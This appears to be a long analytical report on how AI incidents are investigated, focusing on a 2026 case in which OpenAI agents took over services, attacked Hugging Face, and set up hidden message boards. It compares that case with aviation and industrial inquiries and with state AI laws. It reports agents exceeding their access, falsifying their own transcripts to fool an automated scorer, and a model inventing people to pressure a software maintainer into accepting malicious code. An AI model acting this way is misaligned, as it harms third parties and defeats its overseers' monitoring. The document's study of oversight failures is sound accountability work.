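OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, has stronger wording. The company wrote that early signals "should have" triggered a response and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings "also contributed to this incident," an explicit admission of an organizational cause. Oddly, the longer report, which contains the supporting dates, has only the milder version.

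Neither document explains the decisions. The technical report mentions the June 27 advice in one sentence, and the blog post doesn't mention it. OpenAI did not say who gave the advice, who received it, or why stopping seemed unnecessary. It also left the May sighting, the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart out of the report's closing table of key technical events. These omissions may be deliberate because the table covers technical events, but the table does include the responders' work on July 5 and July 19.

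OpenAI also didn't say whether a deadline affected the restart. Both documents mention its upcoming Astra model, but neither connects Astra's schedule to the restart. There may have been no deadline, and the main research model was never meant for public release. Still, OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a service they depended on. An investigator would want to know who approved the restart and what effect another week's delay would have had.

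OpenAI's remedies show more about the organization than its account of events does. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It was also building tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company. These remedies suggest that authority to stop a run had been unclear and that stopping one had been slow, though OpenAI did not say so directly.

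One new rule addresses the June 27 decision particularly well. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whereas NASA's managers asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI's system had classed the June alert as one of the most severe.

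OpenAI also had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of many models, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Uber similarly had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding work, but it did not say who had decided to leave evaluations out or whether anyone had objected.

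The company became more open over time. On August 10, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice for weeks that agents were colluding. On August 26, OpenAI disclosed that one team had seen the message board in late May and that responders had recognized a message board in June. This made the company look worse, because its staff had seen the warnings but missed their importance.

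### The separate review

OpenAI was still reviewing its response process on August 26. It said the review would guide further improvements, but did not commit in either document to publishing the results. That review is the most likely to explain the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart.

The company also said that outside lawyers had helped with its response, along with experts "retained to assist counsel." One of these experts was the security company CrowdStrike, which checked key findings. Companies often hire investigators this way after a breach, which in the United States can let them claim legal privilege over the experts' notes and reports.

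Courts do not always accept that claim, and it does not protect underlying facts such as the time of an alert. But it might cover an expert's written opinion on whether staff should have stopped the run in June. OpenAI did not say in its report whether it would claim this protection. Cruise waived it for some of its lawyers' communications, which helped the public learn what its executives had discussed.

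OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of its nonprofit foundation, provided independent oversight. The committee has some power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony by committee member Zico Kolter that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the campaign also lists the events around the Hugging Face attack as a warning sign about the nonprofit's independence. OpenAI did not disclose when the committee first heard about the message board, so it is hard to tell whether the committee knew about it and failed to act or did not know.

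### The terms for METR and Redwood

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on July 29, eight days after it publicly admitted responsibility. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the May sighting, the July 19 alert, and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

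The seven agreed questions were narrower still. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. None of the seven covered decisions by OpenAI's staff. The effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies were out of scope.

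METR could therefore say little about the June 27 advice or the July 7 restart, even though both fell within the dates the investigation covered. It reported that OpenAI had approved the restart, but it was not asked to judge whether that decision was reasonable. The investigation also did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had earlier recommended that such inquiries examine both.

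OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could describe the general terms of this arrangement, and it states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Some of the noted omissions are significant, including details of how OpenAI trained and used the main research model. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response.

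In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

This unusually candid disclosure shows why refusing payment does not make investigators fully independent. Although METR didn't need OpenAI's money, it needed future access, which gives it a reason to be lenient, much like a hired firm that hopes for more work. Readers can't tell which passages the judgment calls affected.

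### What METR's evidence could show

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, then about 200 more. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set. OpenAI preferred to proceed with what METR already had, because assembling the rest would take substantial time.

METR then estimated that it was missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and said METR had seen roughly 30 percent of it. After a second request, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. With these, METR could confirm that its collection covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

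The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, its report would have been less complete and METR would have known much less about what was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, though they had to keep asking.

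Three weaknesses remained:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified actions. Those METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time, and METR could not exclude the possibility that it had lied.
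- METR saw only one transcript from before July 6. For the ten days after June 26, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts probably made some agents look better than they were. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and METR had to correct it.

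These problems affect the account of the agents more than that of the company. METR had little evidence about OpenAI's staff to begin with. It spoke in some depth to nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behavior and how OpenAI had assembled the data. By comparison, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people about Cruise and read their messages.

METR was still willing to question OpenAI's explanation of the attack within the agreed scope. OpenAI's technical report described the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that learning about the scoring program was the more important motive. METR's evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because an AI model classified the agents' reasons and the two motives often overlapped.

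### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also investigated and published a technical report on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found this report more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report is almost all text and leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

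Hugging Face's evidence helped identify the attacker. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. During its own investigation, it had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same storage account.

Readers can use Hugging Face's account to check OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not control it. METR used both companies' timelines for technical details of the attack, and the date Hugging Face gave for cutting off access matched the transcripts. But the check covers only what happened on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could establish when the attackers arrived and what they took, but it could not know why OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June.

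Hugging Face also pressed OpenAI to disclose more. On July 25, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue also asked for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, so his company stood to gain from keeping up the pressure. OpenAI had promised a technical report the day before, in a statement to Fortune (2026).

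### The German website

Nine days after OpenAI and METR published, outside researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website in the spring and used it as another message board. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) put the number of posts at nearly 20,000. The discovery made the limits on what OpenAI and METR had covered look more important.

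Reuters, in a story quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. According to the senator's office, the researchers thought OpenAI had known by June. Neither date is certain, but both fall before the August 26 report, which does not mention the website.

OpenAI's report covered the Hugging Face attack and listed other services that agents had used in it. It omitted a takeover in the spring that was not part of that attack. The omission may be consistent with the report's stated subject, but it made the problem look smaller than it was. METR could not have filled the gap because it had agreed not to assess whether agents had attacked unrelated targets.

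Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had found traces of the agents on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. According to Fortune (2026), Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack and that the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German site but did not say when.

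These cases make it more likely that people at OpenAI had become used to such behavior. Researchers there told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. The senator's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while." This looks like normalization of deviance, but a few remarks cannot establish it. An investigator would need the internal discussions from May and June to see whether staff had accepted the behavior or had not understood it.

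### The dispute over the terms

In a letter of September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused OpenAI of limiting the independent audit. He wrote, citing The New York Times, that the company had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week. He asked why OpenAI had restricted the dates, whether it had refused any requests for information, and when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

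The letter's complaint about dates is largely right. OpenAI formally allowed METR to cover 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. The letter is less reliable about METR's findings. It describes agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, whereas METR reported that the agents had risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were hiding from people.

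Fortune (2026) collected similar objections from press coverage and other commentary. Critics asked why the investigators had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had not stopped the evaluation when it found the message board. More time would have helped METR with the transcripts, but not with the second question, which was outside the investigation's scope.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that stories about rogue machines distract from the company's neglect of "very basic engineering practices" and let it avoid responsibility. She said such practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. That seems too strong, since the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI's own account supports much of her criticism. It describes shared login credentials, missing monitors and a run that continued after June 27. METR's investigation,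 by design, produced much vivid material about the agents and very little about the company's choices.

METR defended the exercise as "an excellent precedent." It praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during OpenAI's own investigation, answering questions openly and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR has an interest in encouraging such invitations, so its praise carries less weight than the data it received. Sharing the transcripts was a substantial concession because companies closely guard their models' raw reasoning. The findings appeared quickly, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

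OpenAI had legitimate reasons for some of the limits. It was still repairing its systems, and publishing every detail of the agents' methods could have helped other attackers. Those reasons apply much less to excluding its staff's conduct. An investigator could have interviewed the on-call team about June 27 without learning how to break into Artifactory.

The main argument for accepting METR's terms is that without them, there may have been no outside investigation. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law on advanced AI did not even require OpenAI to report the attack. METR could ask to investigate wider questions, but if OpenAI refused, METR could only accept the narrower ones or leave.

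## Whether independence explains the difference

METR investigated under terms OpenAI set and learned little about OpenAI's managers. A more independent investigator might have learned much more, and the earlier cases mostly support this.

| Inquiry | Appointed by | Scope set by | Power to compel evidence | Witness protection | Control of publication | Organizational causes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
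| Columbia board | NASA's chief, who later added outsiders | NASA at first, then the board | Relied mainly on NASA's cooperation | Confidential statements | The board | Schedule pressure, normalized deviance, a weak safety office |
| NTSB on Tempe | President and Senate | NTSB | Subpoena | Report barred from civil damages suits | NTSB | Poor supervision and risk assessment, weak state oversight |
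| KNKT on Lion Air | Indonesian government | KNKT | None over Boeing | International limits on releasing statements | KNKT, after other countries commented | Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but not the reasons for them |
| House committee on the 737 MAX | The House | The committee | Subpoena, held in reserve | Whistleblower hotline | The committee's majority | A financial incentive to limit training, pressure on staff, weak FAA oversight |
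| Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | None | None of its own in statute | The government | The decision to stop replacing keys, poor security culture |
| AI companies' postmortems | The company | The company | Managers can instruct staff | Blameless custom at some companies | The company | Sometimes a launch decision, rarely the pressure behind it |
| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Cruise | Cruise | None | None; legal privilege belonged to Cruise | Cruise | Poor leadership and hostility to regulators, little about safety |
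| METR on Hugging Face | OpenAI, by invitation | OpenAI | None | None reported | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Almost none |

Who appointed the investigators does not alone reliably predict what appears in the last column. KNKT was as independent of Boeing as the House committee was, but it could not get Boeing's e-mails. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and still harshly criticized its executives on the one subject Cruise had asked it to examine. OpenAI investigated itself after the sycophantic update and admitted that it had overridden its testers.

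The cases also differ in ways unrelated to independence. The transport accidents killed people, and most of the AI incidents did no comparable harm. The transport investigators also had far more time. OpenAI took a week to publish its fuller account of the sycophantic update, which is too little time for even an independent investigator to interview dozens of managers.

### Famous reports are a selected group

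People still read the Columbia report largely because it blamed NASA's management. A collection of famous investigations will contain more findings that blame management than a random sample would. Most of the NTSB's aviation cases involve small private planes, and in many of them the probable cause includes a pilot's mistake.

In studies published in 2004, Chris Johnson, a computer scientist, and Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, counted the causes in a less selective group, the official reports on major US and Canadian aviation accidents from 1996 to 2003. In the US reports, investigators attributed more accidents to human error than to any other single factor. Investigators also cited management or regulation in many reports, but usually as a contributing cause rather than the primary one.

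So the NTSB's Tempe report, which listed the operator's failures before Uber's, is closer to normal practice than the Columbia report is. Independent investigators often identify organizational causes, but they tend to give them less weight than the famous cases suggest. The gap between independent investigators and AI companies is probably real, but smaller than Columbia and the 737 MAX make it seem.

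A better test would hold the accident constant and change only the investigator. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery comes close.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured into an old vent stack, erupted from the top and exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers BP had placed nearby, and injured 180 others.

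BP's own investigators, led by executive John Mogford, published an interim report that May. It concentrated on operators who had departed from the startup procedure and supervisors who had not corrected them. The final report, in December, also found that the refinery had unclear lines of accountability, poor communication between managers and workers, and too little concern for process safety (preventing fires, leaks and explosions). But it mostly covered the refinery itself and included little about BP's senior executives in London.

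The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency modeled on the NTSB, investigated at the same time. Its members are presidential appointees, and it can issue subpoenas. In August 2005, before finishing its own inquiry, it took the unusual step of urging BP to commission an outside panel. BP agreed, paid for the panel, and appointed former secretary of state James Baker to lead it. The panel's 11 members included a union safety official and a former member of the Chemical Safety Board.

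The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 on all five of BP's US refineries, using interviews, site visits, a workforce survey and technical reviews. It criticized people well above refinery managers. It found that BP's leaders had not provided effective leadership on process safety and had paid more attention to personal injuries, such as slips and falls. It recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor. However, the panel was not responsible for explaining the explosion, and it said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs.

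The Chemical Safety Board answered more of that question two months later. After conducting 370 interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, it concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives had weakened safety at Texas City. For example, after merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The Texas City refinery then eliminated a second control-room post, so one operator was watching three units on the day of the explosion. The agency also criticized BP's board and faulted the federal workplace safety regulator for doing too few thorough inspections.

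BP said it strongly disagreed with many of these findings. It had some grounds to dispute the role of the older budget cuts, because six years and several other decisions separated them from the explosion, but the role of the missing operator is much harder to dismiss.

In these three reports, the more independent the investigators were of the company, the higher in the company they traced the causes. A fourth report complicates this pattern. BP had also asked a senior executive, Wilhelm Bonse-Geuking, to review which managers were accountable. His team recommended dismissing several of them, including the group vice president in charge of refining. This internal review was harsher on named individuals than the Chemical Safety Board's report was. BP did not publish the review, which became public in 2007 through victims' lawsuits.

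The Bonse-Geuking review suggests that insiders can find organizational causes when asked to. BP had the access and expertise to look for them, and eventually the will. But the public would have learned nothing from the review if BP had kept control of it. Some AI companies may have similar reviews, and OpenAI's separate review of its response to the Hugging Face incident could be one.

Texas City is only one accident. The later investigators also had more time and could read the earlier findings. By 2007, BP was under pressure from prosecutors, regulators and its own shareholders, which may explain why its internal review was so harsh.

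### What investigators look for

Independence also matters less if investigators are not looking for organizational causes. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) and found that each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. They argued that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions, and that organizations then fix what investigators find.

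Some company postmortems may leave out organizational causes because of the guidance their writers follow, rather than to hide them. NASA's rules direct investigators toward organizational factors, while Google's guidance lets its engineers decide how deeply to investigate. Two equally honest teams could therefore produce very different reports about the same outage.

Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden and also found practical limits. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had an available remedy. An investigator who doubts that anyone will change a budget has little reason to spend a month proving that the budget mattered, whether they work for a public agency or a company.

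The method can't be the whole explanation, because companies choose their methods. OpenAI limited what METR could study, and Cruise did the same with Quinn Emanuel. A company that wanted to know more about its managers could easily adopt NASA's definition of a root cause.

### Hindsight and culture

Outsiders are no better protected than insiders from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Knowing how badly something ended also changes how experts judge the people involved. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to assess the care in medical cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

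Like the doctors who read about permanent injuries, an accident investigator knows how badly things turned out. An investigator from outside may also see only the alarm that turned out to matter, especially after asking for documents about it, whereas insiders remember how many other alarms went off that month.

The best defense against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed workers at Texas City told managers that the workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. That was recognizable as a warning at the time. Investigators can also look at similar decisions that ended well. If OpenAI's staff had let 50 suspicious runs continue that summer and 49 had been harmless, the June 27 advice would look more reasonable, though the policy behind it might still be a bad one.

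Critics of organizational findings also complain that "culture" can explain anything. If the accident is the main evidence that a company had a bad safety culture, blaming the culture for the accident is circular. The Baker Panel found weaknesses at all five of BP's refineries, but the explosion happened at only one.

That last point doesn't rule out culture as a cause, because a bad habit can make an accident more likely at five refineries and cause one at only one of them, just as most drunk drivers get home. The charge of circularity is more serious, but investigators can answer it by replacing the word "culture" with something they can check. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who wrote *Failure to Learn* (2008) about Texas City, looks at a company's bonuses and reporting lines because they shape what people pay attention to. BP's bonuses, for example, gave costs far more weight than safety.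 Readers should probably discount a report that says only that a company had a poor culture, but they can give more weight to one that identifies the bonus scheme and who approved it.

### What METR could learn from Anthropic

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR examine the arguments that its models are safe enough. This access depends on Anthropic's consent, but the terms are better than those of a single visit after a crisis. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again supplied an unredacted version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions.

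METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic, concluding in May 2026 that the company's February risk report had not adequately supported its case about the danger of a model automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's review of October 20, 2026 assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

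Anthropic's consent therefore led to a finding that embarrassed the company and that no outsider could have reached from public documents, which counts in favor of such arrangements. Companies are also becoming used to them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

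METR's review shares weaknesses with the Hugging Face investigation. Readers can't inspect the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's description of them. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. And it was assessing whether Anthropic's argument was sound, not investigating why the company's monitoring was weak. The cause might have been a staff shortage, pressure to meet a launch date or an oversight. To find out, METR would need records of how decisions about monitoring were made, which Anthropic would have to agree to provide.

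### A public body investigates itself

Government investigators do not depend on a company's goodwill in quite the same way, but they can still lack independence from what they investigate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government and, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the summer of 2026, AISI had to investigate its own conduct.

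AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on July 28 through general network monitoring. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

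AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". That is an organizational cause, stated more directly than in most company postmortems. AISI also admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and promised to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

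As is usual in these reports, AISI also did not say who had made the original judgment, who should have revisited it, or whether anyone had asked them to. These omissions matter because OpenAI had admitted on July 21 that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and AISI's agents, which had internet access from the beginning, started doing something similar four days later. An outside investigator would ask what AISI's managers discussed in those four days.

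Some of AISI's language could have come from a company. It described its settings as "common practice" in the field, much as Boeing had appealed to industry-wide assumptions about pilots, and called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attacked, again focusing on the model.

AISI invited METR to conduct an independent review, but the two were still working out its scope when AISI published. If the review covers only the agents, it will have the same main limitation as the Hugging Face investigation, though this time a government will have set the terms.

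### The dismissal of an NTSB member

The NTSB has stronger protection because it is separate from the agencies and companies it investigates, but it has turned out to be less protected from the president.

On May 5, 2025, the White House e-mailed Alvin Brown, a Biden appointee to the NTSB, to end his service immediately. The e-mail gave no reason, although the law required one, so Brown sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge put the main claim on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

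The Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026). On October 31 the judge dismissed Brown's case. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power, so Congress could not shield them from removal.

The NTSB's statute still restricts the firing of members, but under this ruling the restriction is unenforceable. The NTSB keeps its subpoena power and its separate budget request. The effect of losing the protection is harder to measure, because members can wonder whether a report might get them fired even if no president ever fires anyone over one.

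There is no sign so far that this has softened the NTSB's findings. Eight months after Brown's removal, while his case was still undecided, the remaining members blamed a federal agency for the worst US air disaster since 2001. This is only partly reassuring. Many of that agency's failures went back years, so the members could blame it without criticizing a recent decision by the president who could fire them.

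### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Air traffic controllers also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another, a practice that kept traffic moving.

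The NTSB turned to the helicopter crew, who did not keep clear of the jet, and to the overloaded control tower only after that. The contributing factors included an unsustainable arrival rate, the airlines' scheduling practices, and the Army's incomplete safety management system. This order is the reverse of the Tempe report's, and the finding traces the accident about as far into the organizations as any NTSB probable cause has.

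The NTSB issued 50 recommendations. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. The most disputed one concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Using a simulation, the NTSB (2026) found that the equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it.

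Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* notes that the NTSB had already made similar recommendations several times over two decades, but the FAA had not required the equipment. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to require it. Sam Graves, chair of the House transportation committee, objected to the burden on private pilots. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy replied that a portable receiver could cost as little as $400, though fitting an airliner cost around $50,000.

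The ROTOR Act then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under the House's fast-track rules (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). House leaders had a rival bill, the ALERT Act. In February the NTSB told them it could not support that bill because many provisions fell short of its recommendations. House leaders rewrote the bill with the NTSB's help, and the agency accepted that the new text would address its recommendations (NTSB, 2026, *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*). The House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. The two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills.

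In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps that had contributed to the collision. The NTSB had blamed the FAA's inaction, but the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that although the agency could go ahead with ADS-B without a new law, it would prefer direction from Congress.

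Lawmakers announced a compromise on December 7, 2026, more than ten months after the NTSB adopted its report. The compromise would require the equipment on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The leaders expected to attach it to a large year-end bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it also includes an organizational remedy, an expert panel to evaluate how well the FAA manages safety across the agency.

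Lawmakers used the recommendations in the NTSB's report as a checklist, and the NTSB's objections helped to change the House bill. But even with subpoena power, a year of investigation, more than 19,000 pages of published evidence and an accident that had killed 67 people, the NTSB still needed Congress to make the FAA do what the NTSB had been recommending for years.

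## Who can compel evidence from an AI company today

No US agency can do for AI incidents everything that the NTSB does for transport accidents. Some laws require AI companies to report certain incidents, and several authorities can force companies to hand over documents or testify. But the reporting laws mostly require companies to describe what happened, and the authorities with the strongest powers mostly investigate whether a company broke the law.

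In the Hugging Face incident, on-call staff at OpenAI advised on June 27, 2026, that a run did not need to stop, although its agents were using an unauthorized message board. OpenAI did not say in its August reports who gave that advice or why. A law that reaches organizational causes would let somebody find out, so this decision is a useful test of current laws.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

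California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
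- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The Hugging Face attack fits none of these well. The agents falsified some of their transcripts, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, and it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

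Even a reportable incident would produce little information about its causes. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could complete it without discussing management's role. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to demand records or interview staff. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but only with anonymized and aggregated information.

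Another part of SB 53 deals more directly with management. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover internal governance and the response to critical incidents. If a company breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could therefore ask whether OpenAI's staff had ignored a company rule about stopping dangerous runs.

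The weakness of California's AI safety law is that each company writes the safety rules it must follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the group's founder as saying that the law asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In September the group accused OpenAI again, this time of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s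 AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Whistleblowers

The House committee that investigated Boeing learned from a whistleblower about the company's survey of undue pressure. SB 53 gives whistleblowers at AI companies some protection. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

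Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and share those disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. That could leave a dated record of what directors heard. The public account of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee lacks such a record.

But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ed Pierson, who warned Boeing about schedule pressure, was a manager at a factory. His equivalent at an AI company might be a product manager who saw an executive refuse to delay a launch, and that person might well not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations, but rushing a launch may be legal.

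### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed similar laws, but neither was in force in December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect the same day (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
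|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
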